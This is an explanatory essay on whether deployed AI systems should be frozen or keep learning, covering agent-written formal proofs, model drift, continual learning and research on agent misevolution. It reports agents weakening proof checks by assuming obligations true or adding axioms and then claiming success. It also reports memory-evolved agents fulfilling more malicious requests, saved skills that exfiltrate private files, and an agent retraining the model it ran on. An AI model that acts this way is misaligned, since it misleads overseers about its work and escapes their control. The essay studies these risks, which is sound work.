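The result has limits for users of these libraries. Claude patched bugs along the way, and in those cases the proof covers only the patched version. Claude could not complete proofs for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. Most servers and desktop computers also don't use RISC-V chips, and the same library compiled for an x86 processor is a different set of bytes that needs its own proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced what the two companies believe is the first published end-to-end proof of this kind for an x86 Linux program.

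| Project | What the proof is about | What it establishes | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | A kernel with 8,700 lines of C | The code meets its full specification | 20 person-years |
| SPARK collection | 77,700 lines of Ada source code | No run-time errors; correct results for some parts | About 6 hours for one encryption scheme |
| xv6 | The compiled kernel and seven small programs | The kernel stays intact, and specified commands print only permitted output | Two researchers, 102 days |
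| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 compiled test programs | No crash on any input under 64 megabytes | A few weeks |

The no-crash proofs aren't directly comparable to seL4's 20 person-years of work, because never crashing is a much weaker property than meeting a specification. xv6 is the fairer comparison. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, they spent little more than half a person-year on a kernel of similar size. But they are experts, and they designed the main abstractions themselves because the agents were poor at it, so an insurer couldn't expect the same result from its own programmers.

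### How a wrong program can have a valid proof

A proof shows that a program meets its written requirements in a modelled environment (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, 2026). It doesn't show that the requirements match what people want, or that the model matches the world.

A single wrong word could cause a requirements problem for the insurer. If somebody writes "over 30" in the specification where the policy is "at least 30", the agent will write a program that refuses patients at exactly 30, and the proof will still succeed. Somebody has to compare the specification with the policy to catch the error, because the proof is valid and more computing power wouldn't help.

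Philipp's project had a case like this in its software for SSH, the standard way to log in to a distant computer. Both computers derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The standard requires

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. The agent wrote

HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

GNATprove proved every obligation, because none concerned the order. The opening exchange between the computers also worked, since it depends only on H. But the first encrypted message failed when the software connected to OpenSSH, a widely used program that other people wrote. Two copies of the agent's software would presumably have communicated without error, because both would have contained the same mistake. Philipp's agents also wrote their own tests, and an agent that misreads a standard can repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests.

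FrodoKEM had a subtler fault. The scheme comes in several sizes, and one routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The proofs passed, and the code matched the official test values for the smallest size. The error showed up only with the test values for the larger sizes.

Mistakes in the specification can be hard to spot even for someone looking for them. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the model repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists" in the definitions, which is like confusing "for every lock there is a key" with "there is a key that opens every lock". Succinct recommends that people write these definitions by hand and use the model only for the proofs. That is practical only if there are few definitions. For the xv6 theorem about typed commands, the researchers' own definitions take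 up about 4,600 lines, in addition to a hardware model of about 21,000 lines. This is a lot to read carefully, but a small fraction of the 1.6 million lines.

#### When the agent weakens the check

An agent that can't prove a statement may change the statement. Early in Philipp's project, when proof obligations failed, an agent inserted commands that told GNATprove to assume they were true, then reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this. The agent later got a similar result by marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. An automatic ban on exemptions wouldn't work because some code, such as the networking code, legitimately needs one, so a person has to judge each case.

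Kaashoek and Zeldovich saw something similar when an agent struggling with one file-system function altered the function and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The function had a real bug, which the agent had not spotted. Succinct never caught Claude Opus taking such shortcuts. The experience of three teams can't show how common the behaviour is, but a company relying on agent-written proofs should look for it.

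Some of this inspection can be automated. Rocq can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the xv6 project runs this check on its main theorem. The check would not have caught another of the project's problems, a theorem about surviving crashes that assumed the disk went back to its original contents at every restart. The theorem was true, but it didn't show that saved files would survive a restart. An agent had recorded the flaw in a long design document, and the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished. They then had to rework the specifications, and the final theorem covers files that persist through a restart.

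#### Hardware and other assumptions

Even with the right requirements, a proof needs an accurate model of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked theirs by running 77 small tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and comparing the results with the model. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model's disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while the emulated disk could reorder them. The original proofs for the disk driver were valid, but they assumed an ordering that a real disk might not follow. The researchers corrected the model and reworked those proofs.

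The proof also exposed an assumption that ordinary testing had missed. The developers had tested xv6 only on one emulator, which by default turns on a feature that the RISC-V standard leaves off. On hardware that followed the standard, the kernel would have failed to handle some memory accesses, and more testing on the same emulator would not have revealed this.

Philipp's proofs depend on more software than the xv6 theorem does, because they are about Ada source code and nobody has verified the compiler that turns it into machine code. In another case, ten agents built and proved lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. As kirancodes reports in *who watches the watchers*, fuzz testing then found a memory error in the Lean runtime, supporting code that the program needs to run but the proof hadn't covered.

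The software a team runs can also differ from what it has proved correct. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts will be able to pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in 2025 and covered a model of the payment rules. The running software is separate code, and if it departs from the model, the proof remains valid for the model but no longer guarantees that accepted transactions can pay their fees.

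Teams also don't try to prove every property. The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't guarantee that it will print anything, so a system stuck in an endless loop could satisfy it. Shafique and colleagues found hangs like this more often in agent-written programs. The theorem doesn't rule out secrets leaking from one program to another either. Philipp's encryption code could, in principle, leak a key through the time it takes to run, so the team tested for this separately.

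Freezing the core doesn't freeze these surroundings. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that passes its checks and runs well until an updated graphics driver leaves it with less memory. A careful team therefore writes down its assumptions, with version numbers, and keeps checking whether they still hold.

Proofs are still worth doing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer asked a model to restate a piece of software in formal terms, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this a success at finding bugs but note that it doesn't answer whether the software is correct. (Their company sells verification services, so it benefits from the distinction, but the distinction is right.) In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties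 that have been proved. For the insurer, that could mean making a less impressive claim that an auditor could check: "version 1.4 follows the coverage formula for every set of input values, assuming the compiler is correct".

### Why freezing a neural network doesn't make it provable

If doctors send notes in prose, the insurer's core includes a language model as well as code. Freezing the weights makes the model much easier to test, because every round of tests runs on the same network and an engineer can still investigate in July a misreading that a doctor reported in June. Even with fixed weights and randomness set to zero, the model can give different answers to the same input. One reason is that a server may process several users' requests together, which can change the order in which it adds numbers and therefore the rounding. An insurer that wants identical answers has to fix the serving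 software and the hardware too.

The same statistics apply to a frozen model as to code, although the model is less likely to complete a test run without errors. In the invoice experiment, one key field in five was wrong. A random sample of 3,000 fields would measure an error rate like that to within about 1.4 percentage points, and the estimate would hold as long as the model, the prompt and the kind of document stayed the same.

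Proving something about a network is possible when the network is small. Take one with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to show that y is positive whenever x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Then x₁ − x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7, and so is h₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is between −0.3 and 0.1, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.1. The output y is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

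The method is quick, but it gives a wider range than the true one. It combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although no single input produces both, and the true minimum is 0.3. In a deep network, this excess grows from layer to layer until the range is too wide to prove anything. A tool can get exact answers by treating each hidden unit as two cases, zero or above zero, because the network is a linear formula within each combination of cases. But 300 hidden units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools rule out most of them without checking each one, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

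Researchers have long used ACAS Xu, a set of networks of this size, as a benchmark. These experimental networks are designed to prevent collisions between aircraft and take five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. An engineer can state a meaningful property of them, such as that a certain score stays below a limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

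Verification tools have since moved on to larger networks. The benchmarks of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, have included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and by 2025 they also included small vision transformers, which are related to language models. The property usually checked for image classifiers is local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture alters the answer, so each picture needs its own proof. A robust network can still be wrong if it gives the same incorrect answer for every slight variation of the picture. The agent-driven projects of 2026 described above proved things only about ordinary code, so they don't extend what can be verified about networks.

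Large language models are often a thousand times bigger than that image classifier, but specifying what to prove may be a greater obstacle than size. To prove that a model reads charts correctly, someone would first have to define in formal logic the right diagnosis for any note a doctor might write. Anyone who could do that could nearly write a program that reads charts without a model. Narrower properties are easier to state, such as that changing capital letters to lowercase never alters the body mass index the model extracts. A proof of that would be useful, but it wouldn't rule out the model mistaking the mother's diabetes for the patient's in both versions of the note.

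The insurer can still prove things about the code around the model. For example, it can prove that the program approves a claim only if the four values the model returns satisfy the policy, and passes the claim to a person if the A1C is outside the range 3 to 20. The proof covers every possible set of values, so it needs no facts about the weights. The insurer still has to test whether the values match the chart.

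Evidence about a program lasts only if the program is frozen, but the evidence itself has to come from tests and proofs. An insurer that froze its program without testing or proving anything could confirm that the program hadn't changed, but it wouldn't know how many patients it was wrongly refusing.

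## What does a frozen system lose?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay on systems that learn during deployment is mostly a warning, but it also explains why people want them. One example is CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant that finishes training in January. If its weights then stay frozen, it has no information about a programming library released in March. It can't learn a team's coding conventions, and it makes the same mistake on the team's code even after a hundred corrections. Tablan and colleagues make a similar complaint about workplace agents. An agent that solves a difficult request today has to work it out again when the same request comes back tomorrow, so it doesn't get better with use.

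Freezing the program could hurt the insurer in four ways, which have different remedies. The program may become less accurate as claims change (drift). It may lack facts that are newer than the core, such as the name of a new drug. It may repeat an error that a doctor has already corrected, or keep a security flaw that attackers have since learned to use.

### Two kinds of drift

Suppose the insurer's language model reads 99% of short doctors' notes correctly and 90% of long ones. In the year of the tests, nine notes in ten are short, so its accuracy is

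0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 90% = 98.1%

Then several hospitals buy software that produces longer notes, and half of all notes are now long:

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 90% = 94.5%

The model processes every note exactly as before, but its error rate has almost tripled because the mix of inputs has changed, a change statisticians call *covariate shift*.

In the other kind of drift, *concept drift*, the right answer changes for the same input. Suppose the insurer lowers its body mass index threshold from 30 to 27. Out of every 1,000 claims, 60 come from patients without diabetes whose body mass index is between the two thresholds and for whom cheaper treatments have failed. The old program refuses all 60, which used to be correct but is now wrong. Even if it made no other errors, its accuracy would drop from 100% to 94% as soon as the threshold changed.

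The insurer can detect longer notes by measuring their length, without knowing the right answer to any claim. Concept drift may leave the inputs unchanged, so someone has to compare decisions with the current policy to detect it. Monitoring inputs can also cause false alarms, because a shift toward longer notes does no harm if the model handles them as accurately as short ones.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) study this problem in networks that classify the rows of a table. These networks can get worse without any outward sign, and the researchers built a monitor designed to raise an alarm only when a shift does harm. They also tested a version of one network that other researchers had trained to expect drift. It didn't close the gap in accuracy, and it made matters worse on three of their 14 datasets. An insurer still has to measure a model's errors even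 if the model is advertised as resistant to drift.

### How much fixed models decline

Hospitals are a good place to measure drift because they record what happened to each patient. Researchers usually check a model's discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match actual death rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% die.

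A frozen model can keep ranking patients well for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study by researchers in Hong Kong, trained a separate model on each year of admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The 2008 model scored 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 2017 model's 0.878, and the 2013 model scored highest at 0.881. The test year was before the pandemic, which would have been a much harder test.

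A frozen model's calibration is more fragile than its ability to rank cases. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* covers intensive care in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 links between patient characteristics and death, 15 changed significantly between eras after adjustment for other factors. The changes partly cancelled out, so a fixed model still ranked patients well, but it predicted too many deaths in the last fifth of the data.

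The Silesian researchers call this *level drift*, and the remedy is small. If p is the old prediction and p′ the corrected one, then

p′/(1 − p′) = k · p/(1 − p)

with the same k for every patient. With k = 2/3, a predicted risk of 60% becomes 50%, and 20% becomes about 14%. The order of the patients stays the same, and a release that makes this correction changes one number. In *structural drift*, the weight that each characteristic deserves has changed, and somebody has to fit the model again. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* used the one-number correction on a model of heart complications in Kawasaki disease, because the complication affected 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another. That was a difference between places, but the arithmetic is the same for a difference between years.

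Some models did worse, and sooner. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* describes a model for cancer patients at a single hospital. It scored 0.724 on patients from the same period as its training data and 0.663 on later patients, and it underestimated the risk for many of the later group. In *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, a fixed model of early dropout gave probabilities in later years that were hardly better than assigning everyone the average rate.

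A model in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* still ranked 152 later patients well, with a discrimination score of 0.88, but it overestimated their risk and its predictions were too extreme. Neither its inputs nor the share of patients with thirst had changed significantly, so a monitor that tracked only those would probably have missed the problem. Drift may not fully explain the errors, because models fitted too closely to their original data also commonly make predictions that are too extreme.

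Small samples make some of these declines uncertain. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* applied a model of deaths from a heart infection, fitted on patients from 2008 to 2017, to 123 patients from 2018 to 2026. The model predicted that 27.3% would die within 180 days, and 34.7% did, but with so few patients the difference could be due to chance.

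The insurer could keep a frozen model in use longer if it only decides which claims a person looks at first than if it refuses every claim above a fixed risk score. But these are all small statistical models of patients who aren't trying to beat them. A fraud model would presumably become outdated sooner, because people who commit fraud change their methods once the old ones stop working.

### Facts newer than the core

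A frozen language model can still look up new facts if the insurer lets it search current documents. This is often the easiest remedy, but the documents it retrieves can still change. Otherwise, the facts have to be added to the prompt or the weights in a new release, which is difficult.

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of updating one small model, Qwen3-8B. One test used four snapshots of Wikipedia from between November 2025 and February 2026. With each update, the model had to learn the facts that had changed since the previous snapshot without forgetting those that hadn't. The researchers scored its answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones.

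GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, scored highest on the changed facts, but only 0.24, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A method that retrains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version did worse, and its score on unchanged facts fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, was the only way of changing all the weights that didn't lose old facts as it learned new ones, but its average gain was just 1.6 points.

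The ranking changed in another test, where the drift was slow and noisy. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. Keeping the model close to its previous version now helped, raising accuracy on future years from about 50% to 62%. Reinforcement learning and rewritten instructions made the predictions worse.

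A team preparing a release therefore has to know what kind of change it is responding to, and even then it may recover only part of the loss, though larger models may do better than this one. When a single fact matters a great deal, such as which drugs the policy covers, the insurer is safer putting it in a table that ordinary code reads.

### Mistakes that users have already corrected

The most direct evidence that correcting an agent's mistakes improves its later performance comes from Tablan and colleagues' bank agent. On the first attempt at each of 97 tasks, the version that would receive corrections solved 9 and the version without memory solved 6, a difference well within chance. By the fourth attempt, the version with corrections solved 23, while the version without memory had not improved. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, went from 26 tasks to 48 with corrections and did not improve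 without them, so it isn't clear that better models need this kind of learning less.

Performance did not improve on tasks that were new to the agent, although its memory already held lessons from dozens of others. The researchers think this is because the tasks have little in common. An insurer could expect a gain like the one on repeated tasks if it gets the same awkward request every week, but not if its difficult claims are all different.

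Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested tasks that are different but related. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks should need fewer queries later on. The researchers ran each system with and without its past experience, and measured

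gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best of 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 given the plain history of its earlier work, gained an average of 25.4% of the possible improvement over six kinds of work. Most of the special memory systems did worse, and the most expensive one gained only 8.6%.

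Gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasts and 43.6% on the database. The top system gained almost nothing on poker, on work in an unfamiliar codebase, or on comparing medical studies, where experts had confirmed that there was something to learn. These results are for models from spring 2026, and later models may learn more from experience.

An agent can also learn by changing its weights. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Gemma 4 E4B, a long series of related tasks, 1,800 in AI research and 2,000 in office work. The agent attempted each task once and a simulated user judged the result once, so the agent might never find out what a better attempt would have looked like. Under the researchers' method, the agent tries each task seven more times when the computer is idle,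 starting from a restored copy of the original files. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's feedback into a marking scheme and grades the new attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts.

The table gives the average difference from a frozen agent over the whole series, in points out of 100.

| Method | What changes in use | AI research | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
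| Practice attempts (Tan and colleagues) | Weights | +10.66 | +4.54 |
| Training on the one real attempt | Weights | +5.63 | −0.44 |
| Retrieving past successes | Memory | +2.49 | +0.92 |
| Writing reusable skills | Instructions | −1.07 | −6.50 |

On office work, two of the four methods left users worse off than a frozen agent would have. Tan and colleagues attribute the weakness of memory and skills partly to small models, which often fail to read a stored skill or carry it out.

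Very strong models may do worse when given notes from earlier work. In *REM* (2026), such notes helped coding agents of middling ability but lowered the strongest agents' scores by several points, though with only one run per model. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that on web tasks, giving an agent distilled lessons could work better than showing it similar past cases. On tasks with software tools, several methods that distil lessons did worse than showing similar cases.

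Experience can also help a group of agents while harming a few of its members. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) compared 13 agents that had spent 30 hours on a virtual island with 13 identical newcomers. When the goal was to build many tall towers, 62% of the experienced agents built more than two, and 15% of the newcomers did. But two of the experienced agents stopped at four blocks when they tried to build as high as they could, which was lower than any newcomer.

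Much of what an agent learns survives freezing. Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large read notes written by Claude Sonnet 5 but not add to them. It succeeded on 28.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% without notes and 17.0% when it learned from its own corrections. Tan and colleagues stopped training their agent at the end of the series and tested it on 200 new research tasks. It scored 41.2, compared with 21.3 for the original. A company can therefore collect corrections in production and use them to improve the next version before freezing it, but users will still encounter the old mistakes until that version is released.

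### Security flaws that attackers have learned to use

A core with a security flaw can become more dangerous without changing, because attackers keep learning. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency published its account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on November 24, and Martin (2026) summarises it in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

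The attackers use software that security teams wrote to test their own defences, and run it on cheap open models or on better ones through illegally resold access. The software works faster and searches more thoroughly than people without such tools, learns immediately from failed attempts, and costs little to run. The weaknesses it finds are old ones, but according to the NCSC, a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

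Leaving a working system alone is much harder to justify now than it was when an obscure flaw would probably stay obscure. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on November 3 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed to the number of flaws suppliers were finding. Large suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month.

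If the insurer's September release included its own copy of the Linux kernel, it has none of those fixes. Most of them probably concern hardware or features that the insurer doesn't use, but somebody has to find out which. Attackers can also learn from each published fix where the older versions are weak.

The NCSC adds that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. A frozen system can still follow that practice, because the next release can include a patch, but the patch arrives later. If the insurer releases a version every 13 weeks and fixes appear at random times, a fix waits six and a half weeks on average, unless the insurer makes an emergency release.

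This supports faster releases rather than a system that learns in use, because an agent that stores every correction from doctors still has the same security hole in its operating system. Software that defends itself might be an answer one day, but David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, has warned that the ideas for it aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

### What a release every few weeks can't recover

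Frequent releases recover a good deal of the other losses too. If a release takes L weeks to prepare and a new one comes out every T weeks, the core is on average

L + T/2

weeks behind the world. With two weeks of preparation and a release every four weeks, that makes four weeks. At the rate of decline in the Hong Kong study, nobody would notice. When the insurer changes its own policy, it can have the new version ready on the day the policy takes effect and lose nothing. The coverage rules are so narrow and stable that freezing them costs almost nothing between policy changes. (Fixed code that has to read varied documents is different: the text-matching rules that got 20.3% of key invoice fields right were inadequate from the first day.)

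Each new version needs its own tests and approvals. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a proposal for models that keep learning after release, argues that losing the previous version's certification is a greater burden than the computing time for an update.

However often the insurer releases updates, a frozen system still loses some abilities, including the ability to adjust to a single user. Suppose one clinic writes patients' weights in pounds and leaves out the unit, while all the others use kilograms. Every clinic gets the same release, so the insurer can't simply switch it to pounds. Somebody at the insurer has to notice the problem, then write and test a special rule for that clinic. This soon becomes impractical with thousands of clinics or programming teams, each with its own habits.

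Users can partly work around the problem by stating their preferences with each request. For example, a team could attach a file of its coding conventions, and the core would stay frozen because the file is an input. But people can only write down habits they are aware of, whereas a system that learns from corrections can pick up habits that nobody has thought to mention.

A fault in the middle of a task can't wait three weeks for a new version either. Halfway through Asawa and colleagues' database task, the tables get new names and some of the data changes format. How well the system can recover depends on what is in its core. A language model with frozen weights can read the error message, look for the new table and carry on. The system stays frozen as long as it deletes the conversation afterwards. Locked code can recover only from faults that somebody foresaw. For any other fault, the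 best it can do is stop and pass the claim to a person.

Learning agents often handle this badly too. Asawa and colleagues saw systems keep early, incorrect beliefs about the database even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents whose own experience was outdated succeeded only 46% of the time.

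## What happens when a deployed system keeps changing?

A system that keeps adapting after deployment avoids some of the losses of a frozen one, but its test results describe an earlier version. How much that matters depends partly on whether the change comes from the system learning from its users, an agent altering it during maintenance, or a supplier replacing one of its parts.

### When the system learns from its users

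The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that evaluations of a learning system go out of date, because users soon get a different model from the one evaluators tested. CodeBot, the Initiative's imagined coding assistant, could drift in several ways without anybody attacking it. It could learn to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, and so become more capable than the evaluators reported. It could also learn to refuse less, because users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose and the model learns from their satisfaction. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously during one.

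The insurer would have its own version of the refusal problem, because doctors complain when the program wrongly refuses a patient but rarely when it wrongly approves one. A system that learned from these complaints could end up approving too many patients, even if every complaint was justified, because it would get almost no examples of patients it should have refused.

The Initiative worries most about lessons stored in weights. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that hold everything else it knows, so later learning can overwrite its safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Nobody can reliably remove a single bad lesson from the weights, so the developer would have to restore an older copy and lose everything the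 model has learned since.

One response is to evaluate the system continuously. The main difficulty is that a thorough evaluation takes time, and the model in use keeps changing while the evaluators work. The Initiative objects that the model would learn from the evaluations too, and might learn to pass them without becoming safer. This part of the argument seems weaker, because an evaluator can copy the current weights, test the copy with learning turned off, and then delete it.

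The January 2026 essay says that continual learning at scale hadn't yet reached frontier models, so its warning is about what could happen. The evidence that something similar does happen comes from experiments on agents in test environments.

### The misevolution experiments

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it *misevolution* when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They looked at changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of its steps).

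To study weights, the researchers took models that had trained themselves on coding problems they had invented. All the models gave fewer safe answers on standard tests than before, although the training problems contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over the 200 training steps the researchers followed. Extra safety training then raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained itself. This fits the Initiative's claim that what a model learns in its weights is hard to remove, though it was only one attempt at a remedy.

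In the memory experiment, a coding agent fixed ordinary software bugs over three rounds and wrote down the strategies that worked. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps so that it would solve more coding problems. The researchers asked each agent to write malicious programs before and after the change, and again after adding a short warning to its instructions.

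| | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The seemingly harmless new workflow made three attempts at each task and tended to select the most complete program. When the request was for malicious software, it could therefore select a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

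The workflow result is poor evidence for freezing. An optimiser can finish its work during development, and freezing the system after that would preserve the less safe version. The remedy is to repeat the safety tests after any optimisation, even one that changed only the order of the steps.

A simulated customer-service agent provides a better argument for freezing, because it changed while serving users. Shao and colleagues let it collect memories over 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds lead to high ratings. The test had only ten questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But an evaluator's approval at round 50 would no longer have been correct at round 60, which is what the Initiative means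 by an evaluation expiring.

The tool experiment is harder to interpret. Agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered, such as unpacking a file that an attacker might have prepared. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. The introduction gives "over 76%", but that is the figure for the worst of the eight models. The researchers didn't compare these agents with agents that wrote a new tool each time, which might have made the same mistakes.

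#### Harmless memories

The memory experiment also left open whether the content of the notes caused the damage or whether any long addition to the prompt would have done so. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Keeping the weights fixed, they had agents running on seven models build up memories from harmless tasks alone, then gave them harmful requests. On all three tests, all seven models carried out more of the harmful requests with the memories than without.

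A second comparison replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On a test of web browsing, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests with no memory, 51% with memories, and 38% with the extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. Claude's five-point increase could be chance on its own, but the pattern was similar for all five models in this comparison, so the content of the memories is the likely cause of the increase.

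The researchers' explanation is that memories of successful tasks show how to get things done but not when to stop. The more such memories an agent retrieved at once, the less safe it became. Storing examples of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

However, *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents with 400 threats placed at eight different depths in a conversation, reports that agents are least safe at the very start and become substantially safer after five to ten ordinary tasks. The two findings may be compatible, since a running conversation is different from a store of distilled advice. Experience changes how safe an agent is in a direction that is hard to predict, so somebody has to measure its safety again.

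#### One bad job that becomes a habit

A more direct problem is that a system can save a harmful procedure from one task and reuse it in later ones. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up a small program that sends private settings files to an outside address whenever someone saves their work, and to save this as the team's standard setup. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks for the standard setup. The agent looks up its saved procedure and sends out that person's private settings too.

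Researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for saving procedures, called skills, for later use. Each agent did nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then three harmless tasks in a new session where only the saved skills remained. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Agents that saved nothing caused almost no harm. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

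Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience makes an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request, while Mao and colleagues found that such experience rarely makes an agent do harm when the request is harmless. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of request. An insurer should worry about both kinds of failure, because some of the people who send it documents will be trying to cheat it.

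Mao and colleagues also tried checking the skills, using one agent and two methods of saving them. Each rate of harm in the table comes from 150 test tasks.

| Check on saved skills | Caused harm | Finished the harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Keep only skills that prove useful | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing set of security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve, the researchers' own check | 4.0% | 40.7% |

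SafeEvolve lowered usefulness by only 0.4 points during the learning phase, the figure given in the abstract, but by almost 13 points in the new session. A gentler version kept most of the usefulness (52.0%) with 5.3% harm, slightly worse than SecureClaw on both measures. SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differed in harm by a single task out of 150, so neither is clearly better.

The same agent with no saved skills caused harm in 1.3% of tasks but finished only about a quarter of them. Freezing the skills was therefore the safest choice but the least useful. Checked skills may be worth the extra risk for a programming assistant that works on disposable copies, but they wouldn't be for the insurer's coverage decisions, since the rules are written down and there is little to learn.

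Harm stored in memory is easier to undo than harm stored in weights. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), removing the accumulated memory made attacks succeed much less often. But deleting all of it also deletes the useful lessons, and finding one bad note among thousands takes work. Self-improving agents can also get worse at tasks they had already mastered. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports this for changes to workflow, skills, weights and memory.

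### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

A company that keeps its system from learning can still lose control of it during maintenance. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that used one open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download and change) for two jobs. One copy powered an application that turned plain English into database queries. Another powered the coding agent that maintained the application. Both loaded their weights from the same file.

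The queries had to be in "kelp", a language the researchers had made up. The model had never seen it, and the application got 0% of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly, without mentioning training or replacing the model. The agent worked out that the shared model was causing the errors, trained it further, and replaced the old weights with the new ones. From then on, the application and every new copy of the agent ran on the altered model.

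This is a reasonable engineering response to the request. A model that doesn't know a language can learn it through training, and the researchers had given the agent the weights, the training tools, and a way to deploy the result. The agent didn't break through a barrier to get this access, so the experiment shows only what an agent may do when given it.

Agents were more likely to suggest retraining if they had the weights and training tools, and less likely if there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application. Capable models suggested retraining even without a hint in the task or the files, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

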